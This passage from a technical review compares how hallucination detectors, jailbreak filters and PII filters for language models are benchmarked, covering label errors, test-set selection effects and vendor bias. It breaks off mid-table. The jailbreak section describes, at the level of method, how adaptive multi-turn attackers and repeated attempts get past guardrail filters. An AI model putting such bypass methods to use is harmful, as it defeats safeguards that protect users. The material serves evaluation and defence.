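A Llama 2 model with 13 billion parameters, fine-tuned on RAGTruth's own training answers, did better, with an F1 of 78.7% across all three tasks. Its F1 was 88.1% on restaurant descriptions but only 59.1% on news summaries, where it missed nearly half of the summaries that contained hallucinations. Two years later, a probe combined with LettuceDetect reached an overall F1 of 82.0%, only about three points higher.

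The large differences between tasks can also inflate a detector's overall score. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) warns that features of a task may correlate with the hallucination label, so a detector could do well by recognising the task. On the full RAGTruth collection, a rule that flags every restaurant description and passes everything else would catch 55.5% of the bad answers and flag 19.2% of the good ones, for a balanced accuracy of 68%, without comparing any answer with its source. Results for each task are therefore more informative than the overall score.

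### Corrections to RAGTruth's labels

RAGTruth's labellers missed many hallucinations. Blue Guardrails, a company that sells a hallucination detector, published corrected labels as *ragtruth-plus-plus*. According to *RT4CHART* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), two annotators independently reviewed 408 of the test answers, and the number of marked spans rose from 86 to 865.

Yu and colleagues then relabelled nearly the whole test set, 2,675 answers. A language model's judgements differed from the original labels on 1,546 of them. Two of the researchers reviewed those answers and settled their own differences by discussion. They found at least one hallucination in 676 answers originally labelled clean. The new version has 1.68 times as many answers labelled as containing hallucinations as the original, and 3.1 times as many marked spans.

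Some of the new spans mark clear errors. One source reports that an illness affected 100 people, 95 passengers and 5 crew, but the model wrote "100 passengers and 5 crew". Another source names a plaintiff as Joe Doe, and the model wrote John Doe. Generalisations that go beyond the source make up the largest group, at 39% of the new spans. For example, one source calls a country the easiest place from which to enter another, while the answer calls it a "common route". A reasonable labeller might accept that, so the increase probably reflects a stricter standard as well as more careful reading.

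The detectors' scores change considerably with the new labels. LettuceDetect's published F1 on the original labels is 79.2%, but Yu and colleagues measured 68.1% on their version and 37.1% on Blue Guardrails' version. Its precision was above 90% on both, but its recall was 54.5% on the first and 23.3% on the second. LettuceDetect was trained on RAGTruth's original training labels, so it makes sense that it would miss the kinds of error that those labellers missed.

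RT4CHART, the researchers' own detector, had an F1 of 84.5% on their labels and 77.6% on labels from Blue Guardrails. The second figure is better evidence because the researchers did not produce those labels. The first deserves some caution because RT4CHART uses a language model to check claims, a language model also chose which labels to review, and the researchers made the final decisions. However, they checked 70 of the answers they had left unchanged and found over 98% of the labels correct.

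Language models aren't reliable for checking the labels, either. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) used three LLM judges on 176 answers that RAGTruth marks as clean. The judges flagged 74.4%, 78.4% and 97.7% of them as hallucinatory. Some of the flagged answers probably do contain errors that the labellers missed, but a judge that flags nearly every answer doesn't help much in finding them. The paper doesn't present the result as proof that the labels are wrong.

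Researchers still use RAGTruth's original labels. *CORTEX* (June 2026) calls it the only public RAG collection with human labels precise enough to test detectors word by word. *LEMON* (October 2026) uses the released labels unchanged for three models. A new detector that scores high on RAGTruth may therefore have learned to miss the same hallucinations its labellers missed.

### People disagree about what to mark

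Labellers miss errors in other test sets too, not just RAGTruth. For *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025), the researchers marked errors in summaries themselves, then reviewed more that a language model suggested, which raised the total from 1,627 to 2,131. They couldn't decide whether some of the suggestions were errors.

For RAGTruth, the two labellers agreed on 91.8% of whole answers and 78.8% of spans. Cases where they differed considerably got a third review. Agreement was harder to reach for *MEMERAG* (2025), a multilingual RAG test set, where it was 0.45 in an early round, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. *MEMERAG* then added the label "Challenging to determine" and gave the annotators a flow chart.

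Long reference texts make labelling harder. Even after two rounds of training, individual annotators for TRIVIA+ were right only about 77% of the time. When two of them agreed, they were right 89% of the time. Chen and colleagues therefore collected up to six labels per item and later removed several annotators whose work was poor.

Labelling with a language model is cheaper than using people, but it gives LLM judges an unfair advantage. Chen and colleagues found that one judge's F1 on TRIVIA+ was 0.929 against LLM labels and 0.692 against human labels. The judge and the labelling model were probably making the same mistakes, which counted as correct when the judge was scored against the LLM labels.

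### FaithBench and the effect of choosing hard cases

*FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2025) is a set of 750 summaries on which detectors do badly, partly because the researchers selected for summaries that detectors disagreed on. The summaries came from ten language models in Vectara's public ranking, and many of the researchers worked at Vectara. They ran five detectors, including Vectara's own HHEM and a GPT-4o judge, and kept articles where the detectors disagreed on at least seven of the ten summaries. They then removed articles with garbled or confusing text, which left 75.

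Eleven annotators, most of them specialists in hallucination detection, used four main labels:

- **Consistent:** the article supports the summary.
- **Benign:** the summary adds something that isn't in the article, but common sense or general knowledge supports it and a reader would accept it.
- **Questionable:** people could reasonably disagree about whether it is a hallucination.
- **Unwanted:** the summary contradicts the article, or adds something that neither the article nor general knowledge supports.

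If the shop's chatbot summarised the returns policy and added that customers should keep their receipt, the addition might be benign, but an added promise of free gift wrapping would be unwanted.

The two middle labels caused most of the disagreement. Bao and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Alpha was 0.749 for distinguishing consistent from unwanted summaries, but 0.582 when questionable summaries formed a third group. Both figures describe agreement after the annotators had discussed their differences. Before that, agreement was sometimes no better than chance.

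RAGAS, which splits a summary into claims and has GPT-4o check each one, had the best balanced accuracy in the original tests, at 62.3%. Tamber and colleagues later ran a wider comparison on only the 599 summaries that were clearly consistent or clearly unwanted. When they read each summary as a whole, seven fine-tuned detectors scored between 50.3% and 55.7%, hardly better than guessing. LLM judges scored between 51.3% and 68.8%. Judges given FaithJudge's labelled examples scored between 60.8% and 84.0%.

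The same detectors did much better on other collections of summaries:

| Detector, reading whole summaries | AggreFact | RAGTruth summaries | TofuEval (meetings) | FaithBench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HHEM-2.1-Open | 76.6% | 64.4% | 69.4% | 52.6% |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck | 79.9% | 79.4% | 78.8% | 55.7% |
| GPT-4o as judge | 80.4% | 85.1% | 81.6% | 62.5% |

AggreFact contains summaries from older models. LLM-AggreFact, released with MiniCheck, is a separate collection that combines several datasets of claims checked against documents.

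Much of the drop on FaithBench comes from selecting summaries on which detectors disagree. When two detectors disagree about a summary, exactly one is right, so their average accuracy on a test set made only of such summaries must be 50%, however accurate they are elsewhere. For example, two detectors that are each right 90% of the time and make mistakes independently will disagree on 18% of summaries, and each will be right on half of those. The test set excludes the other 82%, on which both detectors are nearly always right.

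FaithBench is less extreme than this, because it used five detectors and kept all ten summaries of each article. But it used HHEM and GPT-4o to help choose the articles, so both probably score lower on FaithBench than they would on equally difficult articles chosen another way. HHEM's result supports this, because the selection used its verdicts on whole summaries, and its FaithBench score rose from 52.6% to 66.7% when Tamber and colleagues had it check each claim separately.

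So a detector that scores 55% on FaithBench won't necessarily be wrong on 45% of a shop's answers. FaithBench is more useful for showing how detectors fail. Bao and colleagues analysed the mistakes of 13 detectors, and for nine of them, over 70% of the mistakes were unwanted hallucinations that the detector passed as consistent. On hard cases, most of these detectors let errors through far more often than they raise false alarms.

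Scores also depend on how each paper treats borderline summaries. Bao and colleagues counted questionable summaries as hallucinations and benign ones as good, whereas Tamber and colleagues excluded both. GPT-4o's balanced accuracy as a judge of whole summaries ranges from 52.2% to 65.9% across the two papers, varying with the prompt and the summaries included.

### PlaceboBench

*Hallucination Detection Comparison*, by the vendor Blue Guardrails, shows a much larger gap between tools. It uses PlaceboBench, which the company built from 69 questions that healthcare professionals had sent to drug information centres. Seven language models answered each question from official European Medicines Agency documents, giving 483 answers, and people marked the unsupported parts.

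Blue Guardrails then tested seven detection tools, including its own, which gave the right verdict on 94.4% of the answers. The other six scored between 53.6% (Vectara's HHEM) and 62.3% (AWS's guardrail), with RAGAS at 62.0%. The company's tool had an F1 of 92.3% for finding the exact unsupported claims, compared with 22% to 24% for the three others that can do this.

If flagging every answer would be right about 45% of the time, as the company notes, then never flagging any would be right about 55% of the time. The six tools look slightly better than useless against the 45% baseline, but HHEM did worse than the 55% baseline, and AWS's guardrail beat that baseline by only about seven points.

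The way Blue Guardrails set the thresholds may explain part of this. For HHEM, RAGAS and AWS's guardrail, it tried different thresholds on the test answers and kept the one with the highest F1. This should have raised their F1, but the main results are for accuracy, and the best threshold for F1 can be a poor one for accuracy. On this data, flagging everything gives an F1 of about 0.62 and flagging nothing gives zero, so choosing by F1 tends to make a weak detector flag too much. If the company had chosen thresholds for accuracy on the same answers, none of the three could have scored below about 55%, because flagging nothing already scores that much.

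Microsoft's tool can't handle reference texts longer than 55,000 characters, so Blue Guardrails left out the answers that needed them and tested it on the remaining 294, which made the test easier. The other tools ran on all 483 answers, so Microsoft's score isn't directly comparable with theirs.

None of this accounts for a gap of 32 points. Blue Guardrails' winning tool is an LLM-based agent that verifies answers, and it may well be better at reading long medical documents than a small classifier. But the company both built the test set and sells the tool, so the tool and the labels are probably based on the same definition of a hallucination. The 483 answers also cover only 69 questions. An independent test on documents the company has never worked with would be much more convincing.

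### Sardana's comparison asks whether the answer is correct

All the test sets so far, apart from HaluEval, are labelled by whether the reference text supports each answer. Sardana (2025), in *Real-Time Evaluation Models for RAG*, uses correctness as the standard instead, arguing that this is what users care about.

If the shop's chatbot repeats the 30-day limit from an outdated page, a perfect groundedness check will pass the answer, and Sardana's labels will count that as a mistake. A groundedness check can also flag a true answer. In one of Sardana's examples, the reference text is "I am in the United States", the answer is "I am in California", and HHEM gives the answer a low score of 0.3. That score is right for groundedness, but if the speaker is in California, a test of correctness would count it as a false alarm.

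Sardana compared the AUROC of five detectors on six sets of questions. The detectors were HHEM, Lynx, an LLM judge, Prometheus (a language model trained to grade answers from 1 to 5) and the Trustworthy Language Model (TLM) from the company Cleanlab. TLM combines a model's assessment of an answer with its consistency across repeated answers and the probabilities it assigns.

| Test set | What the questions involve | Best detectors |
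| --- | --- | --- |
| FinQA | Calculations from financial reports | TLM and the LLM judge |
| FinanceBench | Simpler questions about company filings | TLM and the LLM judge |
| DROP | Counting and comparing facts in Wikipedia passages | TLM, then the LLM judge |
| PubmedQA | Medical research abstracts | Prometheus and TLM |
| CovidQA | Research papers about Covid-19 | TLM, then Prometheus and the LLM judge |
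| ELI5 | Simple explanations of complicated subjects | Prometheus and TLM, though neither was very accurate |

One FinQA question asks for the yearly interest on $329,897 thousand of debt at 6.2%. The correct answer, about $20.5 million, follows from the numbers in the report, so a detector has to multiply them to check it. That may be why the general-purpose models did better on FinQA than a specialised classifier like HHEM.

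Sardana lists a San Jose State University affiliation, but the study's code is in Cleanlab's own repository, and Cleanlab's product was first or among the leaders on all six sets, so the comparison should carry about as much weight as a vendor's test. The study does have some good safeguards. TLM and the judge both ran on GPT-4o mini, so TLM's lead over the judge did not come from a stronger model. Sardana left out Lynx's results on the four sets that Lynx had seen in training, so the study compares Lynx with the others only on FinQA and ELI5. Sardana also dropped some other test sets after finding many wrong labels in them.

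The labels give some detectors an advantage. Sardana prompts the LLM judge to decide whether the answer is "a good and accurate response", which is close to what the labels record, while Lynx is prompted to check only whether the answer is faithful to the document. A shop that wants to know whether its chatbot sticks to the returns policy could reasonably choose a detector that scored badly here.

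### Why the scores differ so much

The clearest evidence concerns the labels, because researchers have relabelled nearly the same answers. LettuceDetect's F1 fell by 11 points with the labels from Yu and colleagues, and differences in subject or document length can't explain the drop.

The source of the errors and the way testers choose them can matter even more. The fine-tuned detector in Chen and colleagues' study caught 99.3% of errors written on request but only 70.0% of the natural errors in RAGTruth. GPT-4o scored 85.1% on RAGTruth's summaries and 62.5% on FaithBench. Both sets include summaries of news articles, so subject matter is unlikely to explain most of that drop. Some of it may arise because FaithBench's summaries come mostly from newer models, whose errors may be subtler. The mix of errors also varies. Most of RAGTruth's errors are unsupported additions, while Guardrails AI's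 *AI Guardrails Index* describes a test set in which only 269 of 693 errors are "extrinsic".

Long reference texts also seem to hurt. Chen and colleagues divided TRIVIA+ by the length of the reference text:

| Detector | F1, under 1,000 characters | F1, 1,000 to 5,000 | F1, over 5,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-tuned Mistral-7B | 0.725 | 0.702 | 0.504 |
| SelfCheckGPT with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.739 | 0.732 | 0.508 |
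| LLM judge (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 0.712 | 0.722 | 0.621 |

All three detectors scored lower on texts above 5,000 characters, and the judge's score fell the least. Part of the drop could come from a different share of bad answers in the longest group, since F1 depends on that share. The labels for long texts may also contain more mistakes. But the pattern fits how some detectors work. A classifier that reads a document in chunks can miss evidence spread across several of them, and one detector in the study could not process 14% to 22% of TRIVIA+ because the texts were too long.

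RAGTruth scores are weak evidence of how well a detector handles long documents, because the dataset's reference texts average 381 words and the longest has 1,749. In PlaceboBench, nearly two in five answers had a reference text of more than 55,000 characters, or roughly 9,000 English words. A detector chosen for its RAGTruth score could therefore have to check answers against documents several times longer than any in that test.

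The effect of subject matter is the hardest to isolate. Sardana found that some detectors worked well on certain test sets and barely beat chance on others, but those sets differ in the reasoning they require as well as in their subject. FinQA and FinanceBench are both about finance, but FinQA requires calculations, while FinanceBench mostly requires finding the right line of a table. PlaceboBench differs from RAGTruth in subject, length, answering models and labellers, so detectors' low scores on it don't show that medical text is especially difficult.

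To separate these causes for its own chatbot, the shop could have the same people label 200 real answers about its returns policy and 200 about its much longer terms and conditions, using the same rules. If a detector then flagged many more good answers about the terms and conditions, different labelling standards would be an unlikely cause. The shop could then test whether giving the detector only the relevant clauses fixed the problem.

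## How jailbreak and PII filters are measured

A jailbreak filter needs two test sets, one of jailbreak attempts and one of harmless requests. Suppose the shop tests a filter on 200 attempts to make its chatbot break its rules and on 1,000 ordinary customer messages. If 30 of the attempts get past the filter, the attack success rate is 15%. If the filter blocks 20 of the ordinary messages, the false positive rate is 2%.

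In this simple form, the attack success rate is the share of attempts that pass the filter, or 100% minus recall. Like recall, it means little without a false positive rate.

### Choosing the harmless requests

The false positive rate depends heavily on which harmless requests the testers choose. A filter can easily pass "Do you deliver to Leeds?", but one that reacts to violent words may block "What kills moths in a wardrobe?" In *SoK*, Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025) tested filters on 805 everyday instructions from AlpacaEval and 1,000 requests from OR-Bench that look dangerous but aren't. The highest false positive rate for any filter was 8.3% on AlpacaEval and 22.1% on OR-Bench. NotInject, one of the test sets in *Confidently Wrong* (2026), consists entirely of harmless prompts containing words that are common in attacks.

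In *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation* (2025), Zizzo, Cornacchia and colleagues at IBM tested 15 defences on two large groups of prompts. The published scores imply that one defence, modelled on NeMo Guardrails' input check, blocked about 36% of the harmless prompts in the first group and over 60% in the second. Testing on the first group alone would have badly underestimated how often the filter blocks harmless prompts like those in the second.

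A very low false positive rate can mean that a filter rarely blocks anything. In *HE-Guardrail* (2026), Meta's filter Llama Guard blocked 33 of 1,805 harmless prompts, while the filter JBShield blocked one. The paper attributes JBShield's low rate to a more permissive rule, and JBShield also stopped fewer attacks than Llama Guard.

Error rates measured on small test sets are also imprecise. A filter that makes no mistakes on 1,000 harmless prompts could still have a true false positive rate of about 0.3%. A chatbot that receives 10,000 harmless messages a day would then needlessly refuse about 30 of them.

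### Passing the filter and getting a harmful answer

An attempt can pass the filter and still fail, because the model may refuse to answer. Wang and colleagues therefore define attack success rate more narrowly, counting an attack as successful only if it passes the filter and the model then gives a harmful answer. They call the share of attempts that pass the filter, whatever the model then does, the "pass guardrail rate". *SelfGrader* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) likewise counts an attack as successful only if the user receives a harmful answer.

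The results below are for Llama 3 8B, a small open model, averaged over nine kinds of attack. GPT-4o graded each answer from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and only a 5 counted as a successful attack. Counting lower scores as well would have raised the figures in the last column.

| Filter | Attempts that passed the filter | Attempts that also got a harmful answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | All | 23.7% |
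| Perplexity filter, checking prompts | 95.8% | 23.9% |
| Llama Guard, checking prompts | 70.4% | 22.7% |
| Llama Guard, checking answers | 22.5% | 22.5% |
| Prompt Guard, checking prompts | 59.7% | 16.3% |
| GuardReasoner, checking prompts | 28.0% | 13.5% |

The perplexity filter, which blocks text that looks statistically unusual, stopped almost no attacks. The 23.9% attack success rate mostly reflects the model's own refusals, since it refused about three-quarters of the attempts without any filter. The filter didn't make the model less safe, either. Some of the attacks generate new prompts for each filter, so differences of a few tenths of a point mean little.

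Llama Guard blocked 30% of the jailbreak attempts when checking prompts, but the attack success rate fell by only one percentage point because most of the blocked attempts would have failed anyway.

Pass rates are also misleading for comparing a filter that checks prompts with one that checks answers. Every attack a prompt filter lets through counts as a miss, even if the model then refuses. An answer filter misses only when it lets a harmful answer through, so its pass rate is also the rate at which harmful answers reach users. Llama Guard's pass rates make it look three times better at checking answers than prompts, although it gave users about the same protection in both places.

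The shop needs the narrower attack success rate to assess the risk with its current model, and the pass rate to see how much the filter would contribute if the shop switched to a model that refuses less often.

If the shop checks both prompts and answers, it can measure each stage separately. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) uses jailbreak attempts known to produce harmful answers, and reports the share that the input check misses and the share of those misses that the output check catches. If the input check misses 20% of the attempts and the output check catches 75% of those, the user receives harmful answers from 5% of the attempts.

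For robots, testers can also measure whether the harm takes place. In *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave dangerous instructions to simulated household robots controlled by GPT-4o. Without a guardrail, 47.7% of the attacks ended in the intended harm. A version of Llama Guard that read only the instruction failed to intervene 40.0% of the time, and harm followed in 20.1% of cases. Another guardrail, RoboGuard, failed to intervene 82.1% of the time, but harm followed in only 23.9% of cases. A robot can fail to carry out a dangerous instruction that its guardrail missed, so the miss rate alone overstates the physical risk.

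### When the attempts come from an unfamiliar source

Filters often do much better on prompts that resemble their training data. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) measured the difference using 105,000 prompts from 18 public collections. About 47% were malicious, including jailbreaks, openly harmful requests and instructions hidden in documents. Fomin works at Zenity, which sells security for AI agents.

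The main detector was a probe on the hidden states of Llama 3.1 8B. Fomin first trained and tested it on different prompts from the same collections, which gave an AUROC of 0.996. Fomin then left out one collection at a time, trained the probe on the rest and tested it on the missing one. The AUROC fell to 0.912. With three other models, it fell by 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points.

One likely reason is that the collections are easy to tell apart. Several contain only malicious prompts and several only harmless ones, so a probe can label a prompt correctly by recognising which collection it came from. Fomin trained a classifier to identify the source, and it was right 96.6% of the time. But removing 14 features that seemed to depend on the source hardly changed the AUROC, so Fomin doesn't claim that those features caused the drop.

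The probe's performance also varied widely between collections, which the average does not show. Its recall ranged from 42.8% to 98.9% on the collections that contained only malicious prompts. It flagged 0.4% of the prompts in one harmless collection and 17.4% in another, which consisted of emails from the energy company Enron.

Fomin compared the probe with existing filters and with Llama 3.1 8B as an LLM judge:

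| Detector | Jailbreaks caught | Harmless prompts flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 48.5% | 0.4% |
| Llama Guard | 28.9% | 3.0% |
| LLM judge | 60.0% | 4.4% |
| Fomin's probe, threshold of 0.5 | 71.2% | 6.8% |
| Fomin's probe, threshold of 0.9 | 59.5% | 3.7% |

The probe caught the most jailbreaks at the lower threshold, but it also flagged the most harmless prompts. At the higher threshold, it did about as well as the judge. Llama Guard scored low partly because it is designed to catch openly harmful requests, and it caught 97.4% of those. Across four versions of the judge's prompt, its recall on instructions hidden in documents ranged from 11%, with 1.4% of harmless prompts flagged, to 93%, with 18.9% flagged.

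Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, found a much larger drop. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard was right on 91.0% of prompts from public collections but on only 33.8% of 145 new ones. However, Young wrote the new prompts to be hard to detect, and nearly all of them were harmful, while many of the public ones were harmless. The result therefore can't show how much of the drop occurred because the prompts were unfamiliar.

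### People adapt to the filter

People trying to get past a jailbreak filter can see what it blocks, try something else, and share what works. A filter can therefore become less effective in use while its score on last year's attempts stays the same.

Attackers can improve their chance of getting past a filter just by trying more times. If a filter blocks 95% of attempts, and each attempt has the same independent chance of success, someone who makes 20 attempts has a 64% chance of getting at least one through (1 − 0.95²⁰). A test set with one attempt per goal would give an attack success rate of 5%.

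Wang and colleagues included automated attackers that changed their prompts in response to the system. The most successful one planned and revised its approach over several turns. It got a harmful answer 91% of the time with no filter and 92% with GuardReasoner checking prompts. GuardReasoner kept the rate at or below 14.3% for each of the other eight kinds of attack, so you can't tell from its average attack success rate of 13.5% that it failed nearly completely against this attacker. Two other attackers also adapted their prompts but succeeded at most 3% of the time, so adaptation alone doesn't explain the result.

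Testing on a held-out collection of prompts, as Fomin did, also doesn't measure how well a filter withstands attackers who adapt to it, because nobody wrote those prompts in response to that filter. Fomin cites Nasr and colleagues (2025), who used adaptive attacks to bypass twelve recent defences.

Anthropic invites people to attack its filters to measure how much effort it takes to find a new way past them, which a fixed test set can't show. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports the number of serious weaknesses found per thousand queries and the average time taken to find one. The count covers only people who had more than 5% of their queries refused, because others may have been using their access for ordinary work.

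These results depend on the participants' skill and motivation, so they are harder to reproduce than a score on a fixed test set. A shop could use both methods, rerunning a fixed set after every update to catch old failures that return and occasionally paying people to look for new ones.

Anthropic also measures false positives on real traffic. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that its filters raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 randomly chosen conversations, or about 19 extra refusals, some of which may have been correct. Anthropic was testing its own system, but ordinary conversations should be a better guide to needless refusals than prompts chosen to provoke them.

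### Labels and matches for personal data

A PII test set marks the exact characters of each personal detail and gives each one a type, such as name or phone number. Suppose a member of the shop's staff writes:

"Priya Shah of 12 Elm Street, Leeds wants to return a Rosa Blake jacket, so please call 555-0142."

Suppose a PII filter checks a sentence that contains three personal details: a name (Priya Shah), an address (12 Elm Street, Leeds) and a phone number. The sentence also mentions Rosa Blake, a clothing brand. The filter masks "Priya Shah" and "Rosa Blake" as names and "12 Elm Street" as an address, but misses "Leeds" and the phone number.

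Under strict matching, a flagged span counts as correct only if its start, end and type all match the label. The simplest form of partial matching accepts any span that overlaps a label of the same type. Testers can also score each character or token separately.

| Method | Correct | Precision | Recall | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strict matching | The name | 1/3, or 33% | 1/3, or 33% | 0.33 |
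| Partial matching | The name and the address | 2/3, or 67% | 2/3, or 67% | 0.67 |
| Characters | 23 characters | 23/33, or 70% | 23/38, or 61% | 0.65 |

The same output therefore has an F1 from 0.33 to 0.67, depending on the scoring method. Strict matching gives no credit for a detail if the filter leaves out only a comma, while partial matching would give full credit for masking just "Elm". Character scoring avoids both problems but gives more weight to long details. A 20-character address counts more than twice as much as the phone number, even though the number may be easier to misuse.

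*Surprise Masking* (2026) scores masking character by character on PIIBench, whose test set has 308,421 labelled personal details of up to 82 types. Masked characters without a label count as false positives.

Labeling PII as the wrong type may not matter to the shop. If the filter had masked the phone number as an account number, strict matching would count both a false positive and a missed phone number, even though the number would be hidden.

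After masking, the sentence reads: "[NAME] of [ADDRESS], Leeds wants to return a [NAME] jacket, so please call 555-0142." Anyone who sees it can call the number and find out who the customer is, so the share of personal details masked, here two out of three, doesn't measure how safe the document is.

The risk that a PII filter misses something in a document grows with the number of personal details in it. If the filter catches each detail 98% of the time and its errors are independent, it has a 33% chance of missing at least one in a document with 20 (1 − 0.98²⁰). A company planning to publish or share masked documents should therefore also measure the share of documents in which the filter missed nothing.

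Catching more personal details usually means masking more ordinary text. OpenAI's *Contains PII* describes the fixed patterns in the TypeScript version of its guardrails library. The pattern for names flagged any two capitalised words, including "New York", so OpenAI removed it from the default settings, which would leave "Priya Shah" unmasked. The library masks other personal data in a user's message by default, but it can't mask a model's answer, so developers have to block the whole answer instead.

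### OpenAI's Privacy Filter and its corrected labels

In April 2026, OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a free model that can find names as well as details with a fixed format. It reads the words on both sides of each token and assigns the token to one of eight types of private information or to none. A second step joins the tokens into spans.

OpenAI announced an F1 of 96% on PII-Masking-300k, a large set of artificial texts in six languages, and 97.43% after correcting the labels. de Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2026), in *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter*, give more detail:

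| Labels | Precision, by token | Recall, by token | F1, by token | F1, by span |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | 94.0% | 98.0% | 0.960 | 0.926 |
| Corrected | 96.8% | 98.1% | 0.974 | 0.942 |

For the baseline, OpenAI had already matched the collection's labels to its own eight types, dropped labels with no equivalent, and used fixed rules to correct clear errors, such as labels on the word "Unknown".

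For the corrected version, GPT-5.4 reviewed details that Privacy Filter had flagged but the collection had not labelled. It judged that about 10,000 of them were real personal data, and OpenAI stopped counting these as false positives. People checked 100 of GPT-5.4's decisions and agreed with all of them, so its true error rate is probably below about 3%.

But the correction favours Privacy Filter because it covers only details that Privacy Filter found. If a name was unlabelled in the collection and Privacy Filter missed it too, it would not have been counted as a miss. This helps explain why precision rose by almost three percentage points while recall barely moved. A rival filter might have found different unlabelled details, so comparing its original score with Privacy Filter's corrected one would be unfair.

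OpenAI also tried reviewing labelled details that Privacy Filter had missed, to see whether the labels were wrong. People agreed with GPT-5.4 on only 85% of these, so the company did not change the labels.

The scoring method matters more on CredData, a collection of code containing passwords and other secrets. Before OpenAI corrected the labels, Privacy Filter's F1 there was 0.842 by token but only 0.617 by span. It often found part of a secret but got the boundaries wrong.

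In another OpenAI test, Privacy Filter's recall was 91.9% when a phrase such as "This is my home landline number" came before a phone number, but 31.8% when the number appeared alone. If the shop's chatbot asks for a phone number and the customer types only the digits, a filter that reads just that message may well miss them. Giving the filter the chatbot's question as well would probably help.

### Tests on other documents

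In *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, Uppala (2026) tested the model at Florida State University on 32 datasets, without training it further. Five of the English or multilingual results, all using exact spans, are below. The comparison tools are Presidio (Microsoft's free PII detector) and GPT-4o, prompted to list all the personal data.

| Texts | Privacy Filter precision | Privacy Filter recall | Privacy Filter F1 | Presidio F1 | GPT-4o F1 |
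| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PII-Masking-300k | 86.2% | 84.9% | 0.855 | 0.431 | 0.543 |
| Customer support | 46.2% | 84.1% | 0.596 | 0.430 | 0.420 |
| Financial documents | 63.8% | 49.0% | 0.554 | 0.388 | 0.576 |
| Medical consultations | 32.4% | 81.8% | 0.464 | 0.273 | 0.702 |
| Legal questions | 31.4% | 81.4% | 0.453 | 0.285 | 0.587 |

Privacy Filter scored higher than Presidio on all five datasets, but well below the scores OpenAI reported for it. Even on PII-Masking-300k, its F1 was 0.855, compared with OpenAI's span-level baseline of 0.926. Uppala used at most 2,000 texts from each dataset, and differences in label preparation between the two tests may explain part of the gap.

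On customer support, the closest match to the shop's chatbot, Privacy Filter's F1 was 0.975 for email addresses but only 0.394 for names and 0.304 for postal addresses. Strict matching may contribute to the two lower scores, since names and postal addresses have less obvious boundaries than email addresses.

Another likely cause of the low precision on medical and legal texts is that this collection, called SPY, labels only details about the person asking the question, as de Bourcy and colleagues point out. If a patient names their doctor and Privacy Filter masks the name, that counts as an error. After OpenAI trained Privacy Filter on a tenth of SPY's training data, its F1 by token rose from 0.545 to 0.962. Much of that improvement may have come from learning SPY's labelling rules.

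Tonic.ai, which sells a rival PII tool called Textual, reported a very different result in *Benchmarking OpenAI's Privacy Filter* (2026). The company tested both tools on more than 500 documents, including health records, contracts, call transcripts and web pages. Privacy Filter's token-level F1 ranged from 0.18 to 0.65, compared with 0.92 to 0.99 for Textual. Privacy Filter's precision was fairly high, at 77% to 85%, but its recall was only 38% on health records and 10% on web pages.

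Uppala mostly found the opposite pattern, high recall and low precision. Real documents contain unusual formats that artificial ones lack, which could explain some of Tonic's low recall. The two tests also define personal data differently. Tonic counts, for example, a tea company's email address for customer orders as a miss. Privacy Filter targets email addresses that people use privately or that identify a private person, so leaving that one visible is arguably correct.

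Tonic also had a commercial interest in the result, and its product, Textual, had the advantage of familiar documents and labels. After Tonic trained Privacy Filter on 2,000 of its own labelled documents, the model matched Textual on health records, with an F1 of 0.95. On web pages, it was still 10 points behind after training on 10,000 documents. The shop would learn more by labelling a few hundred of its own conversations and running both tools on them.

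### The three categories side by side

These differences make it hard to compare scores across categories. An F1 of 0.80 could be calculated over whole answers for a hallucination check and over single tokens for a PII filter, and a jailbreak filter's score may depend on attempts that people no longer use.

| | Hallucination check | Jailbreak filter | PII filter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What it judges | Claims in the model's answer | Whether someone is trying to make the model break its rules | Personal details in a prompt, document or answer |
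| Evidence it needs | Usually a reference text | The prompt and often earlier messages; the answer for output checks | The text itself, including the words around each detail |
| Who or what causes the problem | The model's mistakes, or poor retrieval | A person who may adapt to the filter | People or documents that include personal data, or a model that repeats it |
| Usual label | Supported or unsupported, for an answer or span | Attempt or harmless, for a prompt or conversation | Exact characters and type of detail |
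| Usual measure | F1, balanced accuracy or AUROC | Attack success rate or recall, with the false positive rate on harmless prompts | Precision, recall and F1, by span, token or character |
| Usual action | Block the answer, add a warning or record the problem | Block the request or answer | Mask the detail, or block the text |

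## Benchmarks that cover several filter categories

A few publishers have tested hallucination checks alongside jailbreak filters, PII filters or both. A publisher usually gives each category its own test set, and sometimes its own measure, so scores for different categories can be as hard to compare as scores from separate studies. They may therefore not show which kind of problem is hardest to detect.

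### Six categories in the AI Guardrails Index

In February 2025, Guardrails AI released the AI Guardrails Index, which compares more than 20 guardrails in six categories. The overview page from Guardrails AI lists the best product in each category and plots the results as F1 scores:

| Category | Best product | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Topic restriction | Restrict to Topic (Hybrid) | 0.93 |
| Jailbreaks | Detect Jailbreak | 0.81 |
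| Hallucination | ProvenanceLLM | 0.77 |
| Content moderation | Toxic Language | 0.72 |
| Competitor mentions | Competitor Check | 0.67 |
| PII | Guardrails PII | 0.65 |

Guardrails AI owns all six products and also assembled the test data. The copy of the Index on its main website repeats the 2025 findings, so the Index describes products from early 2025.

In the hallucination category, Guardrails AI ranked five detectors:

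| Detector | Developer | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ProvenanceLLM | Guardrails AI | 0.766 |
| MiniCheck | Bespoke Labs | 0.752 |
| Detect Groundedness | Microsoft | 0.648 |
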